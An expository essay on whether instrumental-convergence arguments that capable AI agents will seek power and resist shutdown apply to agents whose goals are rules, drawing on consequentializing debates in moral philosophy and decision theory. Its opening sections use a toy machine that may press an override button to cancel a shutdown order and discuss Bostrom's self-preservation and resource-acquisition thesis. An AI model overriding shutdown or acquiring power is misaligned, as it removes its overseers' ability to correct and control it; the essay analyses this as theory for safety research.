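# Recasting non-promotional goals as utility functions over whole histories

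## Two kinds of goal and the argument for treating them alike

Some goals are to bring something about, as when a company aims for a larger market share or a chess program aims for checkmate. Others are to act in a certain way, as when a witness resolves to tell the truth under oath whatever the consequences. This difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI) research because the best-known argument that capable AI agents will seek power applies most directly to agents with the first kind of goal. One way to extend the argument to agents with the second kind is to describe their goals with a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete course of events. If the number is high when the witness tells the truth and low when she lies, she can be described as choosing the course of events with the highest number. Researchers disagree about whether the prediction that agents will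 seek power still holds when goals are redescribed this way.

### Promoting and honoring

An agent serves a promotional goal by making some result more likely or more extensive. It serves a non-promotional goal by honoring a value, keeping a constraint or doing a particular act now. The same value can give rise to either kind. *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit, 2000) compares two pacifists for whom non-violence is the only value at stake. The first holds that people should be non-violent in their own conduct, even if more violence results overall. The second wants as little violence as possible and would wage a war to end all wars. In practice the two often agree, as the Quakers and Bertrand Russell did in opposing the First World War, though they disagreed over the Second.

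Pettit adds in a footnote that a pacifist might care about her own record over her whole life, in which case she could strike one blow today to keep herself from striking ten next year. She ignores other people's violence but tries to minimize her own. A stricter pacifist refuses to strike today even if that means she will strike more blows later. Only the stricter pacifist has a fully non-promotional goal, and many rules stated in ordinary language don't specify which of the two attitudes they require.

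AI developers write goals of this kind for their systems. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic states that Claude should "basically never directly lie", and that this norm should work much like an absolute prohibition. The norm covers only Claude's own sincere assertions. Whether Claude should help with a report on manipulation tactics, for instance, depends on separate principles about avoiding harm. A model that followed the norm would therefore not be trying to reduce the number of lies in the world. For a few high-stakes behaviors, Anthropic goes further and sets what it calls "hard constraints". It prefers these to case-by-case judgment for such behaviors because bright lines make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test.

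### States, histories, policies and utility functions

A toy machine illustrates the other terms. Its operators have ordered it to shut down, and it either complies or presses an override button that cancels the order. It then presses one of three keys. If it overrode the order, each key leads to a different result, A, B or C. If it complied, it can still press a key, but the keys do nothing.

| First act | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
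|---|---|---|---|
| Press override | Result A | Result B | Result C |
| Comply with shutdown | Machine off | Machine off | Machine off |

The machine's only rule is never to press override, and it has no preference among A, B and C. The set-up is similar to but simpler than an environment that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In that environment, an agent can move into a room on the left or the right, or shut down permanently.

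A state is how the world is at one moment, with no record of how it got there. "Result B holds" describes a state, and so does "the machine is off". A history, or trajectory, is a complete record that includes the agent's own acts, such as "the machine pressed override, then key 2, and B came about". Complying and then pressing key 1 is a different history from complying and then pressing key 3, although both end in the same state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history so far. It covers situations the machine will never reach, so the policy of a machine that always complies still specifies which key to press after an override.

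A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which may be states, histories or something between the two, and much of the dispute depends on which of these is meant. Suppose a machine could produce result A by pressing override, or it could comply and an operator could then produce A by hand. If the two endings match in every other respect, a utility function over final states has to give them the same number, but one over histories can rate the first case lower because the machine pressed override.

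When outcomes depend on chance, the agent also has to weigh probabilities. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the usual framework. A decision tree has points where the agent chooses and points where chance decides, and every path through it ends in a final outcome. A strategy, or policy, fixes what the agent does at each choice point. Together with the probabilities at the chance points, it determines how likely each outcome is. An expected utility maximizer follows a strategy whose probability-weighted average utility is at least as high as any other's. If key 1 led to A only 80% of the time and otherwise to B, and a machine valued A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0.85, then key 1 would have an expected utility of 0.9 and the machine would choose it over the certainty of C.

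Tarsney stresses that this assumption is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so it does not limit what the agent ultimately wants. It does limit how the agent chooses, because the agent ranks the branches ahead of it by what they can lead to, ignoring its past choices and the other branches on offer. A rule about which button the machine may press can therefore affect a maximizer's choices only through the outcomes, and in general only if the description of an outcome includes the button press.

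### Instrumental convergence and promotion

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve a very wide range of goals. Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and circumstances. He takes this to imply that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He offers the thesis as a way to predict some of what a superintelligent system would do, even when we know virtually nothing about its final goals.

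Thorstad separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realized from his claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So a thing can help a person achieve their goals without the person being likely to pursue it by drastic means. The example leaves open whether his scruples are themselves goals to promote or limits on how he promotes his other goals.

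Both of Thorstad's claims rest on the idea of promotion. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, makes this dependence explicit by reconstructing Bostrom's argument. The first premise is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, a person has an instrumental reason to open an umbrella if they want to stay dry and the umbrella works, but not if it is full of holes or they want to get wet. The second premise is that acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal. It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

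Bostrom's phrase about increasing the chances suggests a probabilistic account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal when it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be under some baseline. Sharadin argues that no single baseline gives sensible results. If the baseline is doing nothing, for example, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will get the post only by keeping quiet. He concludes that promotion always compares one act with a particular alternative. If he is right, the second premise is much weaker. Having extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but agents seldom face that choice. Having extreme rather than moderate resources would not help an agent buy a stick of gum.

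Buying gum is still a promotional goal, though a modest one. A rule raises an earlier difficulty, because Bostrom's phrase needs an event that can become more or less probable, and it is unclear what that event would be. Take the rule against lying. If the event is that the agent does not lie now, the agent can bring it about by not lying, and ordinarily neither resources nor a longer life make it more likely. If the event is that the agent never lies, early shutdown secures it, and surviving only gives the agent more chances to lie. If the event is that fewer people lie, power may well help, but the goal is no longer a rule about the agent's own speech. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" and who could do more for it by still being around.

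For a toy machine with the goal of result A, pressing override instead of complying would raise the chance of success from zero to one, but for the machine with the rule it lowers the chance of keeping the rule from one to zero.

Non-promotional goals can still require means. Someone who has promised to repay a loan next month needs money and needs to be around until then. Most agents also have goals of both kinds, and a system that must never lie can still find resources useful for its other goals. The gap in Bostrom's argument is only that the fact that an agent has a goal does not by itself imply that survival or resources make anything it cares about more likely.

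### The reply and the counter-reply

Someone who expects convergence to hold for all capable agents can answer that the distinction disappears once outcomes are described fully enough. This answer has a precedent in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the Ten Commandments as an example, ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes in which the agent breaks none. This method depends on counting the act itself as part of its outcome. The reply for AI agents applies the same method to whole histories.

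1. An agent that honors a value or keeps a rule acts in some definite way in each situation it could face, so some policy describes its conduct.
2. For any policy there is a utility function over histories that the policy maximizes. One such function gives 1 to every history in which all the agent's acts fit the policy and 0 to every other history.
3. The agent therefore behaves exactly as a maximizer of that function would.
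4. Convergence results concern agents that maximize utility, whatever their utility functions happen to value.
5. The results therefore apply to agents that honor values and keep rules.

The construction is easy for the toy machine. The function assigns 1 to each history in which the machine complies and 0 to each history in which it presses override. The rule doesn't constrain the keys, so all three compliant histories get the same number. The reply is correct as far as steps 1 to 3 go.

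The trouble lies in how little those steps require. The counter-reply starts by granting them.

1. The construction in step 2 of the reply works for every policy. It works for a machine that always complies, for one that always overrides and presses key 2, and for one that follows no discernible pattern.
2. Hence, whatever an agent does, it maximizes some utility function over histories.
3. A description that fits every possible behavior excludes none. To learn that the machine maximizes some function over histories is to learn nothing about whether it will press override.
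4. Bostrom put forward instrumental convergence in order to predict behavior. Any predictive force it has must come from a further assumption about which utility functions agents have, or about how probable each of them is.
5. Until someone states that assumption and shows that it holds for agents that keep rules, the results do not reach them.

The two sides disagree about step 4 of the reply. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals, not every goal, so "whatever their utility functions happen to value" does not allow us to insert any function at all. An agent with a known and unusual utility function can be an exception, and the machine with the rule plainly is one, because it maximizes its function by complying. A true statement about most utility functions gives no reason to doubt what we already know about this one.

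The counter-reply is limited, though. Even if every behavior fits some function in the class, one behavior may fit far more of them than the others do, and an observer who does not know an agent's goals may reasonably care which behavior that is. Tarsney takes this approach. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and then asks what such an agent would more likely than not pursue. This makes the missing assumption explicit. The predictions are modest because, as Tarsney proves, an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its goals. He thinks the predictions are stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

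This kind of bias depends on whether the random numbers are assigned to final states or to whole histories. The toy machine has four possible final states, three of which can be reached only through override, but its six possible histories are split evenly between override and compliance.

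## Turning moral constraints into rankings of outcomes, 1974 to 2011

The method of ranking outcomes so that the best one always agrees with a moral rule grew out of a debate about rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. He compared it with an "ultraminimal" state, which has a monopoly on all force except immediate self-defense but protects only the people who buy a protection policy. A supporter of the ultraminimal state seems to contradict himself, because he thinks protecting rights is the state's only legitimate job yet accepts a state that leaves some people's rights unprotected.

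### Side constraints and the utilitarianism of rights

Nozick replied that this accusation assumes every moral concern is a goal, an end state for actions to bring about. A person who treats respect for rights as a goal wants to minimize the total of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. Nozick called this position a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces maximizing happiness with minimizing rights violations. This position can require someone to violate rights. Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could help to stop it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. A utilitarian of rights should do so, because violating the man's rights would prevent greater violations by the mob.

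A person can instead treat rights as side constraints on action. In Nozick's formula, the agent maximizes goal G among the acts that don't violate constraints C. The constraints rule out some acts before the agent compares the rest, so the harm the mob will do is not a reason to punish the innocent man. The two positions differ as Pettit's two pacifists do. The supporter of the ultraminimal state is consistent if he treats rights as constraints and also believes that forcing people to pay for others' protection violates their rights, whereas failing to protect someone doesn't. Nozick pointed out that a consistent position may still be unacceptable. He based side constraints on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means, and he largely avoided the question of whether the constraints are absolute or may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

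In a footnote, Nozick asked whether a side constraint could be rewritten as a goal, and called the issue tricky. Each person could give infinite negative weight to his own violations of others' rights, so that preventing any number of violations by other people could not outweigh committing one himself. The rewritten goal would have to contain an indexical expression such as "my doing something", which refers to a different person depending on who uses it. Nozick thought that a careful definition should not let such "gimmicky" rewriting turn a constraint view into a goal view, and later critics developed this objection. He also mentioned a mathematical technique that uses penalties for violating constraints to replace a constrained minimization problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones.

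He had described an even simpler device in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures* (1968). For any theory T that sorts acts into permissible and impermissible ones, however complicated its reasons, let f(A) = 0 if act A is impermissible according to T and f(A) = 1 otherwise. A person who follows T always maximizes f. The function in the previous section's argument about AI agents uses the same two numbers but assigns them to whole histories instead of single acts.

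### Rankings that depend on who is ranking

Consequentialism, as used here, is the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. A consequentialist can accept many ordinary moral judgments by widening the list of things that make an outcome good or bad. For example, if one murder is worse than two accidental deaths, nobody should commit a murder to prevent two accidental deaths. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, explains why this strategy eventually fails. Suppose Franz can stop Hans and Jens from committing one murder each, but only by committing a murder himself. Many people think he shouldn't. Counting murder as even worse doesn't help, because Franz would be committing one murder to prevent two.

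The consequentialist could say that murders by Franz are especially bad. But then Hans ought to commit a murder if that is the only way to stop Franz, and nothing about Franz justifies treating his murders differently. To forbid each of the three men from murdering to stop the other two, a single ranking would have to make a murder by each man worse than murders by the other two combined. No ranking can do this if an additional murder never improves things. A murder by Franz would be worse than murders by Hans and Jens combined, and so worse than one by Hans alone. By the same reasoning, a murder by Hans would be worse than one by Franz alone, so a murder by Franz would be worse than itself.

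The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in articles from 1982 and 1983, considered letting the ranking depend on the evaluator's position. Schroeder quotes his example from Shakespeare. Othello is the "husband, lover and killer of Desdemona", and Sen asks why the moral value of her death must be the same from Othello's position as from an uninvolved person's. If it can differ, the three claims about murder no longer conflict, because Franz's murder is worse from Franz's position, Hans's from Hans's and Jens's from Jens's.

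In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen argued that moral values can be position-relative and still objective, because position relativity can be combined with "authorship invariance", the requirement that a valuation from a given position not depend on who makes it. A bystander can agree, for example, that Othello should regard Desdemona's death as worse than a stranger should.

Philosophers usually express the difference with the terms agent-neutral and agent-relative. McNaughton and Rawling (1998) define a reason as agent-relative if its ultimate statement must refer to the agent whose reason it is. The fact that a lie would mislead a customer is an agent-neutral reason against it, while the fact that the lie would be mine is an agent-relative one. Moral theories can be classified similarly. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives one test, which is whether a theory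 gives everyone the same aims. Everyone can share the aim of minimizing the killing of innocent people, but the aim of not killing innocent people oneself is different for each person.

A ranking can be agent-relative without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Abe could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Unlike a bystander, Abe has good reason to prefer that he keep his promise while the other two break theirs, because he is specially responsible for his own promises. The outcome that ranks highest from his position may be one in which he keeps his promise even though doing so leaves him much worse off.

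### The recipe and the claim of equal verdicts

In *Structures of normative theories*, James Dreier (1993) argues that the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-centered theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. He says that people who confuse the two distinctions make logical errors, especially when they criticize supposedly non-consequentialist theories. The complaint that a ban on lying irrationally allows more lies seems to be such an error, because it assumes that everyone must rank lies the same way. Jennie Louise (2004) reached a similar position, presenting consequentialism as an umbrella covering rival theories.

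Douglas Portmore gave the procedure its best-known formulation. To consequentialize a theory, according to Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), one takes whatever the theory considers relevant to whether an act is right and insists that it is relevant to how outcomes rank. In 2011 he called one way of doing this the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. It has four steps:

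1. Find the feature that makes acts permissible according to the theory, such as not being a lie.
2. Count that feature as part of the act's outcome. An outcome here includes everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, and so it includes the act.
3. Rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. If the theory regards some permissible acts as morally better than others, rank their outcomes higher to the same degree.
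4. Call an act permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

The verdicts agree because the third step copies them into the ranking. If the original theory changes its verdict on an act, the ranking changes with it.

Steps 3 and 4 conflict when a theory allows someone to do less than the best. Suppose you need two painkillers to relieve your pain, and you have exactly two. Two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Most people think giving the pills away is better but keeping them is permissible. If giving ranks higher, step 4 makes keeping impermissible. If the two outcomes tie, the ranking no longer shows that giving is better. Recasters have usually responded by using two rankings and forbidding an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both. One such theory ranks outcomes by how good they are for other people, and separately by total benefit,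 counting the agent's own benefit ten times. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, giving the pills away scores higher on the first ranking, 2 to 0, and keeping them scores higher on the second, 10 to 2, so both acts are permissible.

Portmore also claims that the method always works. Sachs (2008) quotes this claim in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* and names it the Deontic Equivalence Thesis. The thesis is that any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory M has a consequentialist counterpart M* that yields, "in every possible world, the exact same set of deontic verdicts". Deontic verdicts are judgments that an act is permissible, impermissible or supererogatory (better than duty requires).

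M* has to be a single theory that agrees with M in every possible situation, not a new theory for each case, but it may contain a rule that gives different agents different rankings. The thesis covers only verdicts, which leaves open whether M and M* give the same reasons for them, a question that later critics took up. It also covers only plausible theories, which excludes some possible ones. For example, a theory could hold that A is morally better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If rankings of outcomes have to be transitive, so that an outcome above B is also above everything below B, then no ranking matches this theory.

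Campbell Brown (2011) raised a similar problem about situations in which every available act is wrong. A transitive ranking of a finite set of options always has at least one option that nothing else outranks, and step 4 makes that option permissible. Dreier replied that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so the thesis doesn't apply to them. Brown rejects another possible reply, which is to allow cyclic rankings. Numbers also can't represent a cyclic ranking, because "greater than" is transitive.

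### Why philosophers wanted the recast

Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism are still drawn to one part of it, which Foot described in 1985 as the thought that it is always a mistake to prefer the worse of two states of affairs. Foot was trying to dispel this thought, but others wanted to keep it without concluding, for example, that we may kill an innocent person for a slightly larger total of happiness. It seems they can do this if a ranking of outcomes can reproduce ordinary moral verdicts.

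Keeping this appeal requires some reinterpretation. An agent-relative theory sometimes forbids bringing about the outcome that is best from everyone's point of view, but it always permits bringing about the outcome that the agent has most reason to prefer. Sachs gives Portmore's version of this principle and argues that any benefit the recast gains from it is available to both sides. Suppose a non-consequentialist theory, such as a list of commandments, makes no claims about which outcomes are better. Its defender can adopt Portmore's ranking and then also say that people may always bring about the highest-ranked outcome. Sachs therefore calls recasting a "double-edged sword." A consequentialist can still reply that the appeal comes from the claim that acts are right because of how their outcomes rank, which the defender of the commandments can't accept.

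Dreier and Louise instead wanted to show that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is unimportant. On this view, a theory and its counterpart are like the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If the view is right, the recast can't make consequentialism more attractive, because any theory can be described either way. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele (2010) had a practical purpose. They recast moral theories so that they could apply decision theory to them, including to choices made with imperfect information.

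These motives place different requirements on the ranking. All the verdicts must match if the aim is to show that two theories are notational variants, or to calculate with one in place of the other, but not if the aim is a better moral theory. For that last aim, Portmore offered a second method, the Coherentist Procedure, which adjusts judgments about acts and judgments about what people should prefer until they fit together. For example, a theory may hold that a mother should turn her daughter in to the police, while we think she should prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. The Footian Procedure would rank the outcomes to match the theory's verdict. The Coherentist Procedure treats our judgment about her preference as evidence and may lead us to give up the verdict. The result is a less exact copy of the original theory, but the ranking has some support apart from the verdicts it is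 meant to reproduce.

### One lie against five

Suppose Ruth follows the rule that she must not lie now, whatever happens. If she tells one lie on Monday, she will prevent five others. In one version of the case, other people would tell the five lies. In another, Ruth knows that she would give in to pressure and tell them herself, one a day from Tuesday to Saturday. For simplicity, all lies are equally serious and nothing else is at stake. The table shows what each of three rankings implies she should do, and how many lies each ranking counts if she lies on Monday and if she doesn't.

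| What the ranking minimizes | Five lies by other people | Five later lies by Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's lies at any time | Lie (1 against 5) | Lie (1 against 5) |
| Ruth's lies at any time | Don't lie (1 against 0) | Lie (1 against 5) |
| Ruth's lies now | Don't lie (1 against 0) | Don't lie (1 against 0) |

The neutral ranking in the top row treats lies the way Nozick's utilitarianism of rights treats rights violations. The agent-relative ranking in the middle row gives the right answer when the other liars are strangers, but it still treats Ruth's honesty as something to promote over her lifetime. Giving her lies infinite negative weight, as in Nozick's footnote, doesn't solve the problem. In the second version her record will contain at least one lie whatever she does, so both options have infinite negative value and the ranking gives her no reason to refrain. Only the bottom row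 matches the rule in both versions. It is time-relative as well as agent-relative, because "now" refers to a different time whenever Ruth makes a new choice.

None of these rankings works unchanged for everyone. If Ruth's colleague Omar adopted the middle ranking without replacing Ruth's name with his own, he would have to lie whenever that prevented one of Ruth's lies. The bottom ranking also changes with time. On Monday it counts only Ruth's lies that day, so if she still used it on Tuesday, it would allow her to lie freely. The recast rule therefore needs a separate ranking for each agent and time. Schroeder notes that Louise and Michael Smith both made rankings relative to times as well as agents.

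### One function or many

Ruth could try to keep a single fixed ranking by treating earlier lies as worse. Suppose a lie on Monday counts as 100 units of badness, and a lie on each later day is a tenth as bad as one the day before. The five lies from Tuesday to Saturday then add up to about 11, so she refuses to lie on Monday. By Tuesday she can no longer change what happened on Monday, and a lie that day counts as 10 against about 1 for all the later ones, so she refuses again. This ranking never refers to "now", yet it gives the right answer in both versions of the case. The case of one lie against five therefore doesn't by itself prove that a single agent needs more than one ranking.

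A small change to the example does prove it, at least if an outcome records only which lies Ruth tells, when she tells them and how much money she has. Suppose Ruth's only goal is money, but she still keeps her rule against lying. If someone offers her $100 on Tuesday to tell a lie, the rule requires her to refuse, so she has to rank "no lie and no money" above "a lie on Tuesday and $100". Suppose instead that on Monday she has $100 and knows that she will give in and lie the next day unless she spends the money on a way to avoid the situation. The rule forbids her to lie on Monday but doesn't require her to pay to prevent a lie on Tuesday. Since she wants money, she keeps the $100, which means ranking "a lie on Tuesday and $100" above "no lie and no money". She needs opposite rankings of the same two outcomes on the two days, and no fixed set of penalties for lying can produce both rankings.

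The same problem came up in *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, an online discussion of work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One participant wrote that he could represent a strict ban on lying by giving infinite disutility to lying at the present moment, but that he would then need a new utility function for the next moment, and so could not have a stable "Kantian utility function" over world histories. Another participant proposed a single function that assigns negative infinity to every history in which "I lie" is true at any time.

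The second participant's function works if Ruth can always avoid lying later, because a policy of never lying then gets the best score. It fails if she will lie later whatever she does now, for the same reason that infinite weights failed above. He suggested that "I" could exclude a future person whose values someone had altered against the speaker's will. Some of Ruth's later lies would then count as other people's, which an agent-relative ranking handles correctly. But this wouldn't cover a future Ruth who is the same person and merely weaker than she hoped.

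Calling the result of the recast "a utility function" can therefore be misleading. The recipe produces a rule for finding a ranking, and someone has to supply the agent and the time before the rule gives an answer. Brown's version requires even more information, because it assigns a separate ranking to each combination of an agent, a set of alternatives and a possible world. Relativity to agents causes little trouble when there is only one agent, since the agent's name can be written into the function. Relativity to times is more serious, because the usual theory of expected utility assumes that an agent uses the same function throughout a decision tree. Ruth violates this assumption, since on Monday she regards telling a lie on Tuesday for $100 as an improvement, but on Tuesday she refuses to tell it.

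Even a stable function wouldn't show that the agent has a single aim. Nozick made this point in 1968 about ordinary utility theory, which shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent the person as maximizing the expected value of some function. He noted that this doesn't answer Aristotle's question of whether all our actions aim at one thing, because the function is defined in terms of the person's preferences.

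A single function can still represent Ruth's choices if outcomes include the history behind them. Refusing a bribe on Tuesday and spending $100 on Monday both leave her without a lie and without the money, but they are different histories, so a function can rank them differently. A function that ranks the refusal highest, the lie with the $100 in the middle and the Monday payment lowest agrees with her rule on both days.

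## How finely outcomes may be described, from 1991

Ruth's choices fit a single utility function only if refusing a bribe and paying to avoid temptation count as different outcomes, although both leave her with no lie and no money. Decision theorists often split outcomes this way when a sensible person's preferences seem to break the rules of rational choice. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome argued that the splitting needs a limit, because if every difference may count, the rules no longer exclude any pattern of preferences.

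### Preferences over lotteries

The rules in question are axioms, and the best-known set comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. It applies to lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
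2. Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery doesn't make that lottery worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. The function gives every outcome a real number and is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Suppose you prefer visiting Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets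 1, then Bangkok gets 0.75.

Continuity matters most for strict rules. It implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble involving it, however small the chance. Many people say that they wouldn't risk their lives for $10 at any odds. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

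The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given. It doesn't settle whether "a week in Bangkok" is one outcome or several.

### Maurice stays home

Broome's traveler, Maurice, can stay home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home. He doesn't mind turning down the mountains for Rome, since he regards that choice as cultured. His preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the three options fits them, yet he has an intelligible reason for each preference.

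The usual solution is to treat staying home as two outcomes. Maurice then ranks home after turning down Rome above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home after turning down mountaineering. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, fit all three of his choices. The moral recipe likewise makes whatever matters to the verdict part of the outcome.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, uses a second character to show how far redescribing outcomes can go. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only aim is a high return. He hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, and hates Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, for reasons that have nothing to do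 with returns. But if "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's. Any cycle of preferences can be redescribed this way. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can put "A rather than B" at the top of the ranking and "A rather than C" at the bottom.

### Why no choice could reveal a violation

James Dreier's "Rational Preference" (1996) takes up this threat. If every outcome includes a record of what else was on offer, Maurice's three destinations become six outcomes. Rome, for example, splits into Rome rather than home and Rome rather than mountaineering. Transitivity constrains preferences only when they share an outcome, as "home over Rome" and "Rome over mountaineering" did before the split. Each of the six outcomes appears in only one of Maurice's three pairwise choices, so his choices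 can't violate transitivity.

A common defense of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to a person with circular preferences but together return him to his starting point with less money. A trader could charge Maurice a little to swap home for mountaineering, then mountaineering for Rome, then Rome for home. If home is a single outcome, Maurice has paid for nothing. On his own finer description, he has paid to avoid being a coward and is now at home without being one. The trader can then offer him the mountains again, and he will pay again for something he values. Filipović therefore holds that money pumps can't settle the question unless we already assume that outcomes are goods of the kind people exchange.

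The problem is serious for moderate Humeanism, which Broome discusses in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Humeans hold that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. Extreme Humeans stop there, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and usually rely on the axioms of decision theory to identify them. If redescription can make any combination of choices consistent, this addition doesn't restrict anyone's choices, and the moderate position collapses into the extreme one.

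### Two ways to limit the differences

Broome's remedy is to let only some differences between outcomes count, and he states it in two ways that he regards as essentially the same condition. The first treats two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets us list outcomes as finely as we like but requires the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way. Broome calls a difference that can support a preference a "justifier", and in his theory it must affect how good the outcome is. Maurice has a justifier if staying home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly. Herb has none if his hatred of Fiat doesn't make owning Fiat shares any worse, and his preferences then violate transitivity.

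This lets transitivity constrain preferences again, but only with the help of a separate theory of what people may rationally care about. A moderate Humean can't accept such a theory, because it condemns particular preferences even when they are consistent with all the others. The theory is also hard to apply. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice, if he stayed home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a chance to see real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes the outcome worse. That seems to depend on whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two ways of staying home as different, which is what we wanted to find out. If feeling silly counts, it's unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't, and if it doesn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

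Dreier tries to preserve the moderate position without judging individual preferences. He points out that people also have preferences between options that they could never choose between. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home after turning down Rome", because anyone who faces that pair and stays home has turned down mountaineering. But Maurice can still imagine the two and ask which he would prefer. He ranks "home after turning down Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank "home after turning down Rome" above mountaineering. If he would rather go mountaineering even when staying home would not be cowardly, his preferences are intransitive after all.

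Dreier's account gives transitivity content again, but only by applying it to hypothetical preferences as well as choices. Herb can satisfy it, since he may well prefer "Fiat rather than Renault" to Volkswagen when he imagines the comparison. Whatever circular pattern an agent's choices form, the agent can have hypothetical preferences that satisfy transitivity. Dreier replies that the theory still has practical significance, because whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether those are rational depends on the agent's other preferences. This is a fair answer for someone examining her own reasons, but it doesn't help someone who has only a record of another agent's choices.

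Another proposal leaves the description of outcomes to a separate theory. Decision theory would assume that the description already includes everything relevant to the agent, and would evaluate only the resulting preferences. Filipović objects that what Fiat is compared with is highly relevant to Herb, so the description would include it and his preferences would count as transitive. Filipović prefers to stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains, perhaps including Herb's investments. This keeps the axiom strong in those domains, but someone has to specify them, and that boundary may be as hard to defend as Broome's list of justifiers.

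The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two further responses. One is to choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with the rest of a person's preferences, which turns a question about rationality into one about the best explanation of behavior. The other is to accept that the axioms exclude nothing and use expected utility theory only to describe what someone believes and wants, which leaves no grounds for calling Herb irrational.

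### What probabilities add

The axiom of Independence faces the same problem. An example due to Maurice Allais uses 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, you can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. In the second, you can have $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on the other tickets. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. These preferences violate Independence, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option you take.

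Splitting an outcome removes the violation, because winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than simply winning nothing. Suppose utility equals dollars, minus *r* for this disappointment. The first gamble is then worth 2,409 − 0.01*r*, so the certain $2,400 is better if *r* is more than 900. The second choice has no certain prize to regret, so a 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 825, against 816 for the other option.

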